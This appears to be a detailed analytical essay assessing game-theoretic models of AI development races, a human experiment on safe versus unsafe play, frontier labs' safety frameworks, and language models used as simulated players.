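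Emery-Xu and colleagues show that their formulas turn into Armstrong's as m grows without limit. With public information, for example, the leader's safety becomes the gap divided by enmity, as in Armstrong's model. In that limit the two models reach numerical identity, the highest level of agreement. This is good evidence that both teams did their algebra correctly, but it is no evidence about real races, because the newer model inherits Armstrong's assumptions about how capabilities vary and how much safety slows a team down.

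A race between two states that know they are exactly level shows the effect of luck. Solving the newer model for this case gives each state a safety of 2/(me), capped at 1, where e is enmity. With enmity of 0.9, both take full precautions at m = 2, but their safety falls to 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.11 at m = 20. In Armstrong's limit, they take no precautions.

In this model, publishing capabilities makes states compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but makes them cut corners if they turn out to be close. Luck weakens the second effect, so the first outweighs it once decisiveness is low enough. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' plot for μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, private information is riskier than public information up to a decisiveness of about 6, and less risky beyond that. They conclude that openness helps in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, while secrecy is safer once the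 path is clear.

Armstrong's formulas provide a check on the far end of that plot. With private information, k is 1.9 and the risk is 1 − 2.88/5.7, or 0.4947. With public information, the risk is 1 − 1.44/2.7 + 0.54³/(2.7 × 1.44²), or 0.4948. The two are practically equal. If μ were 1.40 instead of 1.44, private information would be riskier even in a perfectly decisive race, by 0.509 to 0.505, and if μ were 1.50, public information would be riskier, by 0.480 to 0.474. The gap may be somewhat wider at moderate decisiveness, since Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the risk under public information falls slightly once m passes 20. Still, nobody knows μ for a real race to within a few per cent, so I would not base a disclosure rule on whether μ is above or below the value at which the two risks are equal.

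Decisiveness itself makes a much bigger difference. When neither state knows its own capability, Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula gives zero risk for these settings until m reaches about 4.8. The risk is about 0.05 at m = 6 and approaches 0.2 as m grows further.

The paper also misstates when public information is riskier in a perfectly decisive race. Its printed condition is that μ exceeds ((e + 1)³ + e²)/(3e). When enmity (e) is 0.9, that threshold is 2.84, nearly twice the μ in the plot, so under that condition the plot should show the reverse of what it does. Armstrong's formulas give (e + 1)² instead of (e + 1)³, and only when μ is at least e + 1. For smaller μ, the threshold comes from the other private-information formula and is 1.439 when enmity is 0.9. The plot agrees with the corrected algebra, so the error seems to be confined to the printed condition, but a reader who relied on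 that condition at this enmity would get the wrong answer for any μ between 1.44 and 2.84.

In both models, each side moves only once, so no side can respond to what it sees a rival do. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information would work differently if states could make agreements and react to each other. A newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison of recent race games, suggests that this matters. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slow pace, which favours openness for a reason unrelated to m.

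### Evidence from past races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases, one for each combination of secrecy and distance from a capable leader.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret capabilities** | South Africa's nuclear weapons programme: low risk | American–Soviet missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| **Open capabilities** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

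The missile race is the best of these stories. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. The United States believed it was far behind and built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, compared with its own 40.

These cases are a weak test of decisiveness, because Armstrong's model fits all four equally well. In that model, too, a laggard takes risks if it knows only that its own capability is low, and holds back if it can see that the leader is out of reach. We therefore cannot infer m, the parameter that separates the two models, from these cases. Both models also define "risk" as the chance that the winner's technology causes a disaster, whereas in the missile race it refers to a growing arsenal, and in South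 Africa's case it refers partly to diplomatic isolation.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as their example of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed. American spending on the project then rose to 0.4 per cent of national income in 1944, and the first test went ahead although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that m is hard to quantify, so they infer it from how certain the participants sounded. But the United States also entered the war in December 1941, which made losing to Germany a far worse prospect. In the model that is a rise in enmity, which would reduce safety even if m had stayed the same.

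Emery-Xu, Park and Trager make a similar argument about AI in a summary for general readers. They point out that leading AI companies published their capabilities and kept investing in safety, which they consider contrary to Armstrong's predictions. Low decisiveness would explain this, but so would low enmity or a large μ, both of which Armstrong's model allows. In the same summary, they caution against changing one's mind much because of any single model, including their own.

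### Whether another competitor makes a race safer

Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams usually add to the danger. With e = 1 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0 to 0.6 with no information and from 0.417 to 0.672 with public information. An exception can occur when information is private. With e = 0.5, the same increase in teams raises the risk from 0.778 to 0.861 if μ is 0.5, but lowers it from 0.030 to 0.013 if μ is 5. When μ is 5, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues still suggest encouraging teams to merge, because the exception is so narrow.

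*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds the opposite, that two is the worst number of competitors and adding more makes everyone less reckless. Each of N players chooses x, the power it allows its technology. A catastrophe follows if the highest x exceeds a threshold that nobody knows in advance, so the most reckless player determines the risk for everyone. If there is no catastrophe, a player wins with probability x^α divided by the sum of everyone's x^α, where α measures how decisive an advantage in power is. Winning is worth π, losing 0 and a catastrophe −1. In an example where the risk rises in proportion to x, with π = 0.1 and α = 30, the risk of catastrophe is 0.417 with two players and 0.32 with five.

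Polborn's result applies only to the safest equilibrium for each number of players, although it is always an equilibrium for everyone to be as reckless as possible. He also assumes that π is at most 1. Enmity on Armstrong's scale equals π/(1 + π), so the result covers enmity only up to 0.5, and Polborn's example has an enmity of only 0.09.

The models differ in how the contest works and in who can cause the disaster. Swapping these assumptions one at a time, following Axtell and colleagues, shows which one makes the results differ. The table uses Armstrong's no-information case and keeps enmity at 0.09. It sets μ at 0.05 because a much larger value would remove the risk in some cells.

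| Contest | Who can cause the disaster | Risk with two | Risk with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's | Only the winner (Armstrong's model) | 0.725 | 0.890 |
| Armstrong's | The most reckless competitor | 0.475 | 0.490 |
| Polborn's | Only the winner | 0.577 | 0.686 |
| Polborn's | The most reckless competitor (Polborn's model) | 0.417 | 0.320 |

More competitors reduce the risk only when both of Polborn's assumptions hold. In Armstrong's contest, cutting a corner raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. In Polborn's, the gain is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which falls from 0.25 with two competitors to 0.16 with five. The expected harm from cutting a corner can also depend on the number of competitors. If only the winner can cause a disaster, a competitor's carelessness matters only when it wins, and its chance of winning falls from a half to a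 fifth. The expected harm then falls faster than the gain, so carelessness becomes more attractive. If the most reckless competitor can doom everyone, the expected harm hardly changes, and the shrinking gain in Polborn's contest makes everyone more careful.

Polborn has since helped to write a model with the opposite result. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The industry's total resources are fixed, and when more firms share them, more of the total goes into speed. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes," Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works. This effect cannot arise in the 2025 model, where firms have no budget to divide and restraint carries no direct penalty.

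These models have conflicting implications for a regulator considering a merger between two AI developers. To choose between the models, the regulator would need to know whether a developer losing the race could still cause the disaster, and whether the merged company would spend more on safety than the two had spent separately.

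## Checking assumed behaviour against real people and laboratories

Algebra can't settle whether a merged company would spend more on safety, because that depends on how companies behave. Every race game includes a rule for how its AI developers make choices, and that rule implies an answer to such questions. Empirical grounding means checking the rule against evidence about real people or organisations, not just checking the model's totals.

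For example, developers that calculate their payoffs and developers that copy others both end up Unsafe, so researchers cannot tell them apart from the totals. They could do so from a record of individual moves, because a calculating developer changes course as soon as the payoffs change, while a copying developer waits until it has seen another developer earn more.

To test a rule, a researcher first writes it as a prediction about what one actor will do next in a particular situation. The researcher finds or creates that situation, watches what people do, and checks whether the prediction matches their behaviour better than a much cruder guess does. Finally, the researcher considers how closely those people resemble the actors in the model. The evolutionary race game built by Han and colleagues is the best example to follow, because Han has since helped run an experiment in which people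 played a version of it.

### How the evolutionary race game works

In Han and colleagues' game, two developers race to finish first. A developer that always plays Safe needs W development rounds, while one that always plays Unsafe moves s times as fast and needs only W/s. In each round the two share a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds, and a Safe developer pays a cost c for its precautions. An Unsafe developer risks detection in each round and earns nothing in a round when it is detected. Whoever finishes first wins a prize B, which the two split if they tie. A developer that has always played Unsafe then has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

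One of the paper's examples has W = 100, s = 1.5, B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1, a detection chance of one half and a setback risk of 60 per cent. Two Safe developers split the prize over 100 rounds, so each gets 50 a round. Each also gets 2 a round from the market and pays 1 for precautions, for a total of 51. An Unsafe developer with a Safe rival takes the whole prize in two thirds of the time, which gives it 150 a round. It also gets 1.2 a round from the market, and the setback risk reduces the total to 40 per cent.

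| Average payoff per round | Rival is Safe | Rival is Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 51 | 1.8 |
| **Unsafe** | 60.5 | 30.6 |

The prize dominates these numbers because the race is short. In a race of a million rounds, the prize would add only about a hundredth of a point per round, so the market benefit and the cost of precautions would matter more.

Each developer follows one of three strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, or a conditional strategy that starts Safe and then repeats the rival's previous move. Developers switch strategies by the usual imitation rule, in which developer B adopts developer A's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(fA − fB))). Here fA and fB are the two developers' average payoffs, and β is the intensity of selection. In this example, when the population is split evenly between always Safe and always Unsafe, the Safe developers' average payoff is 26.4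 and the Unsafe developers' is 45.5. With β at 0.1, the value used in the paper, a Safe developer that compares itself with an Unsafe one copies it almost nine times in ten.

### Laboratories as a population of imitators

Applying this rule to AI companies means assuming that a company judges a strategy by what it earned over whole races, including the prize and any setback. No AI race has finished, so a real company could copy only interim success, such as a rival's revenue or benchmark scores. The rule leaves out forecasts, bargaining, the law and the convictions of a company's staff. In the model, new strategies appear through random changes so rare that the population settles on one strategy before the next appears. The published frequencies are the shares of time that this process spends in each state over a very long run.

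The imitation rule also affects the answer. If the setback risk in the example rises to 70 per cent, an Unsafe developer earns 45.4 against a Safe rival, less than the 51 it would earn by being Safe. Developers that calculate their best choice would therefore stay Safe in an industry that is already safe. Imitators would still spend nearly all their time Unsafe in the long run, because Unsafe developers earn more than Safe ones (34.2 against 26.4) when the population is evenly split.

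The size of the population, which Han and colleagues set at 100, also matters. At the same 70 per cent risk, a single Unsafe developer among 99 Safe ones earns less than they do, and Unsafe developers earn more only once they make up about a fifth of the population. With five developers, a single Unsafe one earns more than the Safe ones (45.4 against 38.7), because each Safe developer meets it in a quarter of its races. A population of 100 therefore makes a safe industry look more stable than it would be under the same rule with a realistic number of companies.

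The rule can reasonably be defended because companies do copy successful rivals, and those that earn more attract staff and capital, so successful practices can spread even without deliberate copying. Han and colleagues also show that, in a large population, which of two strategies is more likely to take over does not depend on β, so the direction of their result is more robust than the frequencies. These arguments are a reason to test the rule, but until recently nobody had done so by having people play the game.

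### The experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a technology company racing against one other participant. In every round, each chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. They then saw each other's move, earnings, position and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

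If both players chose Safe in a round, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. Only players who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. This version has no detection, and a setback harms only the player who took the risk.

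The expected length is nine rounds, but the instructions said ten because of an arithmetic error that Fernández Domingos and Han noticed only afterwards. Over nine rounds, the value of Unsafe play depends greatly on the maximum risk.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 |

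Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, so that they could not choose hypotheses to suit the results. The data did not support the first, that people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60. Nor did they support the second, that a person's general taste for risk would predict Unsafe play. The researchers measured that taste by having each participant choose one of six gambles before the race.

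From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent. The published statistics imply a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, or somewhat more because the two members of a pair influence each other. The study could therefore have missed a small effect, but a large one is very unlikely, even though the higher risk cut the value of mutual Unsafe play by three quarters.

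Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group after seeing that participants in the first two groups did not behave as the original model predicted. People in this group chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time, and the difference from each of the other groups is just significant (p = 0.049 in both cases, after correcting for multiple comparisons). But the researchers ran the three groups on different dates, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent of the 90 per cent group. The differences between the groups are no longer significant in a regression that controls for nationality, sex, age and taste for risk, so it is uncertain whether even the 8-point gap comes from the difference in risk.

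### Rivals' moves and race position

Neither hypothesis was supported, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Such exploration is useful for finding ideas, but a researcher who tries many comparisons will find some apparent patterns by chance.

The best-supported pattern is that people responded to their opponent. For a participant who is level in the race, has just played Safe and would otherwise have a 50 per cent chance of playing Unsafe, seeing the opponent play Unsafe raises that chance to about 65 per cent in the main regression, a clearly significant result. In the regression planned in advance, the chance rises only to 57 per cent, and the p-value of 0.057 just misses the usual threshold for significance. The planned regression allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, so two people who both played Unsafe often are not counted as responding to each other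 for that reason alone. I think people probably did respond to their opponents, but the size of the effect is unknown.

The evidence on race position, which gave the paper its title, is much weaker. In the main regression, the effect of being ahead can depend on what both players did in the previous round. If a participant would have a 50 per cent chance of playing Unsafe when level, the published coefficients give the following chances when that participant is one step ahead.

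| Participant's last move | Opponent's last move | Chance of Unsafe when one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 43% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 48% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 54% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 55% |

Being ahead is associated with more caution only among people who have just played Safe, and the association is clear only when their opponent has too. After rounds in which both players chose Unsafe, which were more common than rounds in which both chose Safe, the leader was if anything more likely to choose Unsafe. Even the result after both played Safe, in the first row, is barely significant (p = 0.048). The p-value rises to 0.113 when the regression leaves out the participant's first move, and is 0.064 in the regression planned in advance. In a simpler regression with one effect for all situations, being ahead is associated with more Unsafe play, though not significantly.

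A player's position also partly results from earlier choices. Unsafe is the faster move, so the players in front tend to have played it more often. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their regressions show associations and cannot isolate the effect of one round on the next. The claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is therefore a hypothesis, which a new experiment could test by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

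Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Humans Are More Diverse*, a study of language models playing this game. They reproduced the main regression to within 0.002, which makes an error in the calculation unlikely. They also sorted the participants by how they played. Half started aggressively and tended to respond to their opponent, 39 per cent started cautiously, and only about 6 per cent belonged to a group whose main trait was catching up. Pham and colleagues warn that the groups are not sharply separated. Fernández Domingos and Han worked on both papers, so the team that checked the arithmetic partly overlapped with the original one.

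### Comparing the model with the players

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model of the experimental game. It keeps the three strategies of the earlier model and adds a fourth, which starts Unsafe and then repeats the opponent's previous move. Their reference setting for selection strength, β = 2, is very strong. Payoffs are totals for a whole race, so a strategy that leads by only 2 points, worth four pence, has a 98 per cent chance of being imitated.

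Under such strong selection, one strategy takes over at each level of risk. At 10 per cent, the strategy that always plays Unsafe takes over. At 60 per cent, it is the one that starts Unsafe and then copies the opponent, so two players who both follow it never play Safe. At 90 per cent, it is the one that starts Safe and then copies. Two players who both follow this strategy always play Safe. Against an Unsafe opponent, it stays half a step behind, loses the race and so avoids any setback. Pham and colleagues give the resulting shares of Unsafe play, which can be compared with participants' choices from the second round on.

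| Maximum risk | Model, β = 2 | Participants | Model's error | Error of a constant 58.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64.0% | 35.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 60% | 98.0% | 55.8% | 42.2 points | 2.6 points |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56.4% | 54.5 points | 2.0 points |
| **Average** | | | **44.0 points** | **3.4 points** |

The constant guess of 58.4 per cent, which ignores the risk, has an unfair advantage because it is the participants' overall average. But a guess of 50 per cent, which anyone could have made before the experiment, misses by only 8.7 points on average. The model also puts the change in the wrong place, predicting almost no difference between risks of 10 and 60 per cent and a collapse between 60 and 90. The participants' only visible change came between 10 and 60.

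The model can be defended on two grounds. The 60 per cent group is close to the point where the predicted strategy changes, so a small change in the payoffs could greatly alter that prediction. More importantly, the model describes the strategies a population reaches after a long period of imitation, whereas each participant played a single race. Pham and colleagues make a similar point about comparing the model with language models, which is that strategy frequencies under selection are a different kind of quantity from a sample of play.

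Participants in the experiment also never saw how other pairs had fared, so they could not copy a more successful strategy from one race to the next. The comparison shows that the long-run outcome at β = 2 describes newcomers poorly. To test imitation itself, researchers would have people play many races, show them what others had earned, and record how often they switched strategies. If people switched more often when the other player's lead was larger, following the curve in the formula, the data would support the rule and provide an estimate of β.

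### Why the later fit is not a test

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for settings that better matched their participants' behaviour. They fixed the mutation rate, the chance that a player picks a strategy at random instead of imitating, at 0.05, and found that the best-fitting β was 0.01. At that value, even a lead of 47 points (the difference between 59 and 12 in the earlier table) gives only a 62 per cent chance of imitation, whereas at β = 2 the same lead makes imitation practically certain.

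They report that the adjusted model reproduces the broad pattern across the three groups, including the small difference between 60 and 90 per cent. This is partly because lowering β moves each prediction away from 0 or 100 per cent and towards 50, and the participants were already fairly close to 50. If β is zero, payoffs have no influence and all four strategies become equally common. Because the strategies come in mirror-image pairs, exactly half of all moves are then Unsafe, whatever the risk.

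This is accommodation, adjusting an explanation to fit results that are already known. Fernández Domingos and Han added the strategy that starts Unsafe because many participants had started that way. They chose the 10 per cent group with an updated model in mind, then set β and the mutation rate to fit three group results. With so many choices and so few numbers to match, a good fit was easy to get. The hydrologists described by Oreskes and colleagues did much the same with their groundwater models.

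One prediction did come before the data it concerned. The updated model implied that differences between groups would be clearer at low risk, and the 10 per cent group played Unsafe more often. The model deserves only some credit for this, because the groups also differed in other ways and almost any theory in which people dislike losing money predicts a difference in the same direction.

A proper test would keep the four strategies, β at 0.01 and the mutation rate at 0.05, and publish predictions for games that nobody has yet played. Researchers could double the prize, make Unsafe twice as fast as Safe, or set the maximum risk at 30 per cent. They could then compare the model's errors with those of a constant guess and of a rival rule with the same number of adjustable settings. They could also check each player's sequence of moves, because an average near 58 per cent could come either from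 a mixture of the four strategies or from people who choose almost at random.

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge most of these limits. Their race is short and simplified, and their four strategies leave out gradual responses to distance and differences in how people learn. They studied only private risk, whereas a failure at an AI company could harm people who had no part in the race. They also note that their main findings came from exploratory analysis, and that every participant had a rival and the same incentive to beat that rival.

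That last limitation matters for the paper's policy advice, which is to focus on reducing competitive pressure. Without a group that played alone, or for a much smaller prize, nobody can tell how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Unsafe also paid more than Safe in every round, so some participants may have chosen it for that reason alone.

### What AI companies have done

The participants were members of the public playing for a bonus of at most £5. An AI company has a board, investors, lawyers and a reputation, and its managers can spend months on a decision. The experiment therefore cannot replace evidence about companies. The most accessible evidence is in their safety frameworks, which describe how the companies will handle serious risks from their most advanced systems.

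In April 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The clause drew criticism, according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Those reports concern OpenAI's practice, which is closer than its stated policy to what a race game represents, but the reviews could also have become shorter because they were more efficient.

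Anthropic, the developer of Claude, went further in February 2026, when the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced its commitment to pause. In the first version, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its systems reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. The third version separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

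Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

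An appendix to the policy contains commitments that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with a highly capable model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay until it can. If one rival adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

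The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps these commitments and states that the company would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. It also requires the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve any decision to proceed that rests largely on the argument that rivals' systems pose risks anyway. The February change therefore replaced an unconditional promise with a mixture of conditional promises and discretion.

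### What such cases say about a model's rule

These documents show that at least two leading developers treat their rivals' conduct as a reason to change their own safety commitments. A model in which each company sets its precautions independently would leave out this influence. It is harder to say which of the competing rules is right. The table compares three of them in their simplest forms.

| Situation | Copies whoever earns more | Repeats rivals' conduct | Calculates its best reply |
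|---|---|---|---|
| A rival cuts safety and prospers | Probably cuts safety | Cuts safety | Depends on its own prospects |
| A rival cuts safety and does badly | Stays safe | Cuts safety | Depends on its own prospects |
| A rival may soon cut safety but has not yet | Stays safe | Stays safe | May change in advance |

Anthropic's account of its decision fits the last row, because it describes preparing for a situation that had not happened. This is hard to reconcile with a rule in which developers only copy success they have already seen. The commitment to match careful rivals looks more like the conditional strategy. The promise to delay while well ahead resembles the behaviour of the leader in Armstrong's race, who can take more precautions when the gap is large and public. A single company's policy thus contains elements of at least three models, none of which is imitation as Han and colleagues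 use the term.

This evidence does not refute imitation, because it consists mainly of what companies say. A company that wants to relax a commitment for commercial reasons has a strong incentive to blame its competitors. A company can also drop a promise to pause without releasing a less safe system. Someone who codes Anthropic's decision as a switch from Safe to Unsafe has therefore assumed the connection between policy and practice that the case was supposed to show.

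*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) has the same difficulty on a larger scale. It graded twelve developers against 65 criteria from established risk-management standards and found that some appeared to have weakened their commitments over time without explanation. Possible causes include competition, a change of management, or the discovery that an earlier rule was unworkable. The study also warns that published documents cannot show whether companies keep their commitments, and that a developer that promises less in public may have stronger internal procedures.

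Companies also tightened some promises while competing with one another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers expanded their frameworks in 2025 with new sections on harmful manipulation, on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and on systems that could copy themselves and operate independently. Anyone who collects only the cases in which a company loosened a promise and mentioned its rivals will find support for a race model, no matter how often companies tighten their promises under the same pressure.

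To gather better evidence, a researcher would choose a set of occasions, such as every major release by a rival, before looking at the outcomes. For each one, they would record how far behind each developer was, what it knew about the rival's precautions, and whether it then changed the length or staffing of its safety testing. The most informative occasions would be those where the rules in the table predict different behaviour, such as after a careless release that went badly for the company responsible. Much of this information is private, and even a complete record would cover perhaps a dozen developers. That might be enough to reject a rule that fails badly, but hardly enough to estimate β.

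## Language models and human players as simulated actors

A modeller who distrusts every written rule for how AI developers behave can have a player make the decisions instead. Armies have long done this with human players in war games. Modellers now also use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both kinds of player can bargain, bluff and try things the modeller never listed. But anyone can read a written rule and object to it, which isn't possible with the rule that a language model or an experienced diplomat follows.

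### How a language-model simulation works

To simulate four competing AI companies, a modeller might write a role prompt for each, specifying whom the language model represents and what that person wants. At the start of each round, the program adds the current state to the prompt, such as each company's progress, its money and its rivals' last moves. The language model replies with an action, usually from a fixed list, and often gives reasons. Once the program has collected all four replies, the results are worked out, the state is updated and the next round starts. Carefully built simulations use ordinary code to decide the results, while looser ones use a second language model, so the outcome also depends on that model's judgement.

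A language model can write a convincing memo after misreading the state of the game, and its next move may not match the memo. Pham and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model could predict its opponent's pattern of play but did not immediately act on the prediction. A memo in which a simulated chief executive worries about falling behind may therefore be poor evidence of why companies cut safety testing.

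Researchers have nevertheless relied heavily on how believable such simulations look. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies in which language models interacted in order to reproduce human social behaviour. In 22 of them the main test was somebody's subjective judgement, and 15 had no other kind. Sometimes the judge was another language model. Most of the studies relied on a single run, although the same prompt can produce different replies each time. (Only one person classified the studies, so the exact counts are a little uncertain.)

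Believability is a poor guide to how closely a model imitates people, because untrained readers struggle to tell a model's text from a person's even when measurements show clear differences. Models' conversations tend to be longer, politer and more articulate than people's. Models can also behave differently. In one simulation of Reddit, early likes and dislikes influenced the simulated users more than they influence real ones.

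When a simulation built on language models reproduces a known social pattern, the match is also weaker evidence for the simulation than it would be for an ordinary agent-based model. Language models are trained on text that includes the scientific literature, so a simulation may reproduce a published finding because the finding was in the training data. Larooij and Törnberg call this data leakage. The problem applies to simulations of AI races, since researchers have been writing about such races for more than a decade.

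One proposed minimum standard requires that the test concern the mechanism or outcome the model is supposed to inform, that the evidence come from human data or from experiments registered in advance, and that the results hold over repeated runs. For example, posts that read like human posts are weak evidence for a simulation of how a recommendation algorithm changes what people share.

Cost is one reason for the single runs. At OpenAI's prices in June 2025, Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a fairly simple simulation of 100 agents would cost $5 a run with the cheapest model and $100 with a better one. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two parameters, ten times each, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 or $100,000. (They give the larger figure as half a million dollars, apparently by mistake.) A race between four companies is much smaller. If each company decides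 once a quarter for five years, the program needs 80 replies from the model. Even with about 750 words of input and 750 of output per reply, the better model would have cost roughly 80 cents a run, so cost is not a good reason to run such a race only once.

### Testing whether a model can follow the race

Pham and colleagues had language models play the race game that Fernández Domingos and Han had given to people. Before interpreting any moves, they tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model Alibaba released in 2024, could follow the game. They asked it 41 basic questions in various wordings and collected 685 answers.

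For example, suppose a race has a maximum risk of 60 per cent and ends after five rounds. Company A plays Unsafe in two of them, and company B always plays Safe.

| Task | Example from the invented race | Qwen's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Look up one round's payoff | What does A earn when it alone plays Unsafe? (2.4 points) | 100% |
| Recall a rule | How far does Unsafe move a company? (1.5 steps) | 97.4% |
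| Score a finished race | What does A have, with the prize, if it avoids a setback? (107.8 points) | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the state | How far has A moved in five rounds? (6 steps) | 37.0% |
| Update the state | How far would one more Unsafe move take A? (7.5 steps) | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | What does A get on average, given its 24 per cent chance of a setback? (81.9 points) | 16.7% |

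This model could explain the rules of the game but usually lost track of the position, on which every sensible decision after the first round depends. A modeller who had only asked it to explain the rules would have concluded that it understood the game. Supplying the result of a calculation raised its overall accuracy from 52.1 to 75.6 per cent, so arithmetic caused only some of its errors.

These error rates come from one small, old model, and frontier models are far better at this kind of arithmetic. But Pham and colleagues did not run the same audit on the seven newer models whose play they report, so a low rate of Unsafe play by one of those models could reflect either a cautious strategy or a misreading of the game.

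### How seven newer models played

Over the first five rounds, the seven models' average rates of Unsafe play ranged from 17 to 83 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people. To explain these averages, Pham and colleagues trained a separate statistical program on each group of players. Each program predicted a player's next move from five facts: the player's last move, the opponent's last move, the gap between the two players, the maximum risk and the round number. The last column of the table shows which fact contributed most to the predictions for each group.

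| Player | Unsafe play, rounds 1–5 | Best predictor of the next move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Opponent's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk, almost perfectly |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing predicts it well |
| People | 56% | Opponent's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Opponent's last move |
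| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, so a modeller might choose it to stand in for people. But the opponent's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people and only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Whether companies would become more careful if they had to publish their safety practices depends on how they respond to one another, which is where this model resembles people least. Claude Opus 5's average can mislead in another way. It played Unsafe 33 per cent of the time overall, but almost always when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent.

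People also varied much more than the models. Pham and colleagues used a program to group similar sequences of moves and positions from the first five rounds. It found eleven patterns, all of which occurred among the human players. But 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, because the program could not assign 52 per cent of its sequences to any pattern.

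Part of this contrast comes from the design. Each model played against copies of itself, whereas people played against other people. The human sample also contained 340 sequences and each model's only 60, so rare patterns had more chance to appear among people. A pattern that 2 per cent of people follow would be missing from about three in ten random samples of 60. Repeatedly drawing 60 people at random and counting their patterns would give a fairer comparison. But sample size can hardly explain why all of Claude Opus 5's sequences followed just two patterns.

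A modeller might try to restore the variety by giving each simulated executive a different personality. Pham and colleagues tried six descriptions of an executive's attitude to risk. Moving from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model, but in the human experiment taste for risk did not predict Unsafe play. So if a simulated company behaves recklessly because its prompt describes a reckless executive, the modeller has assumed the result.

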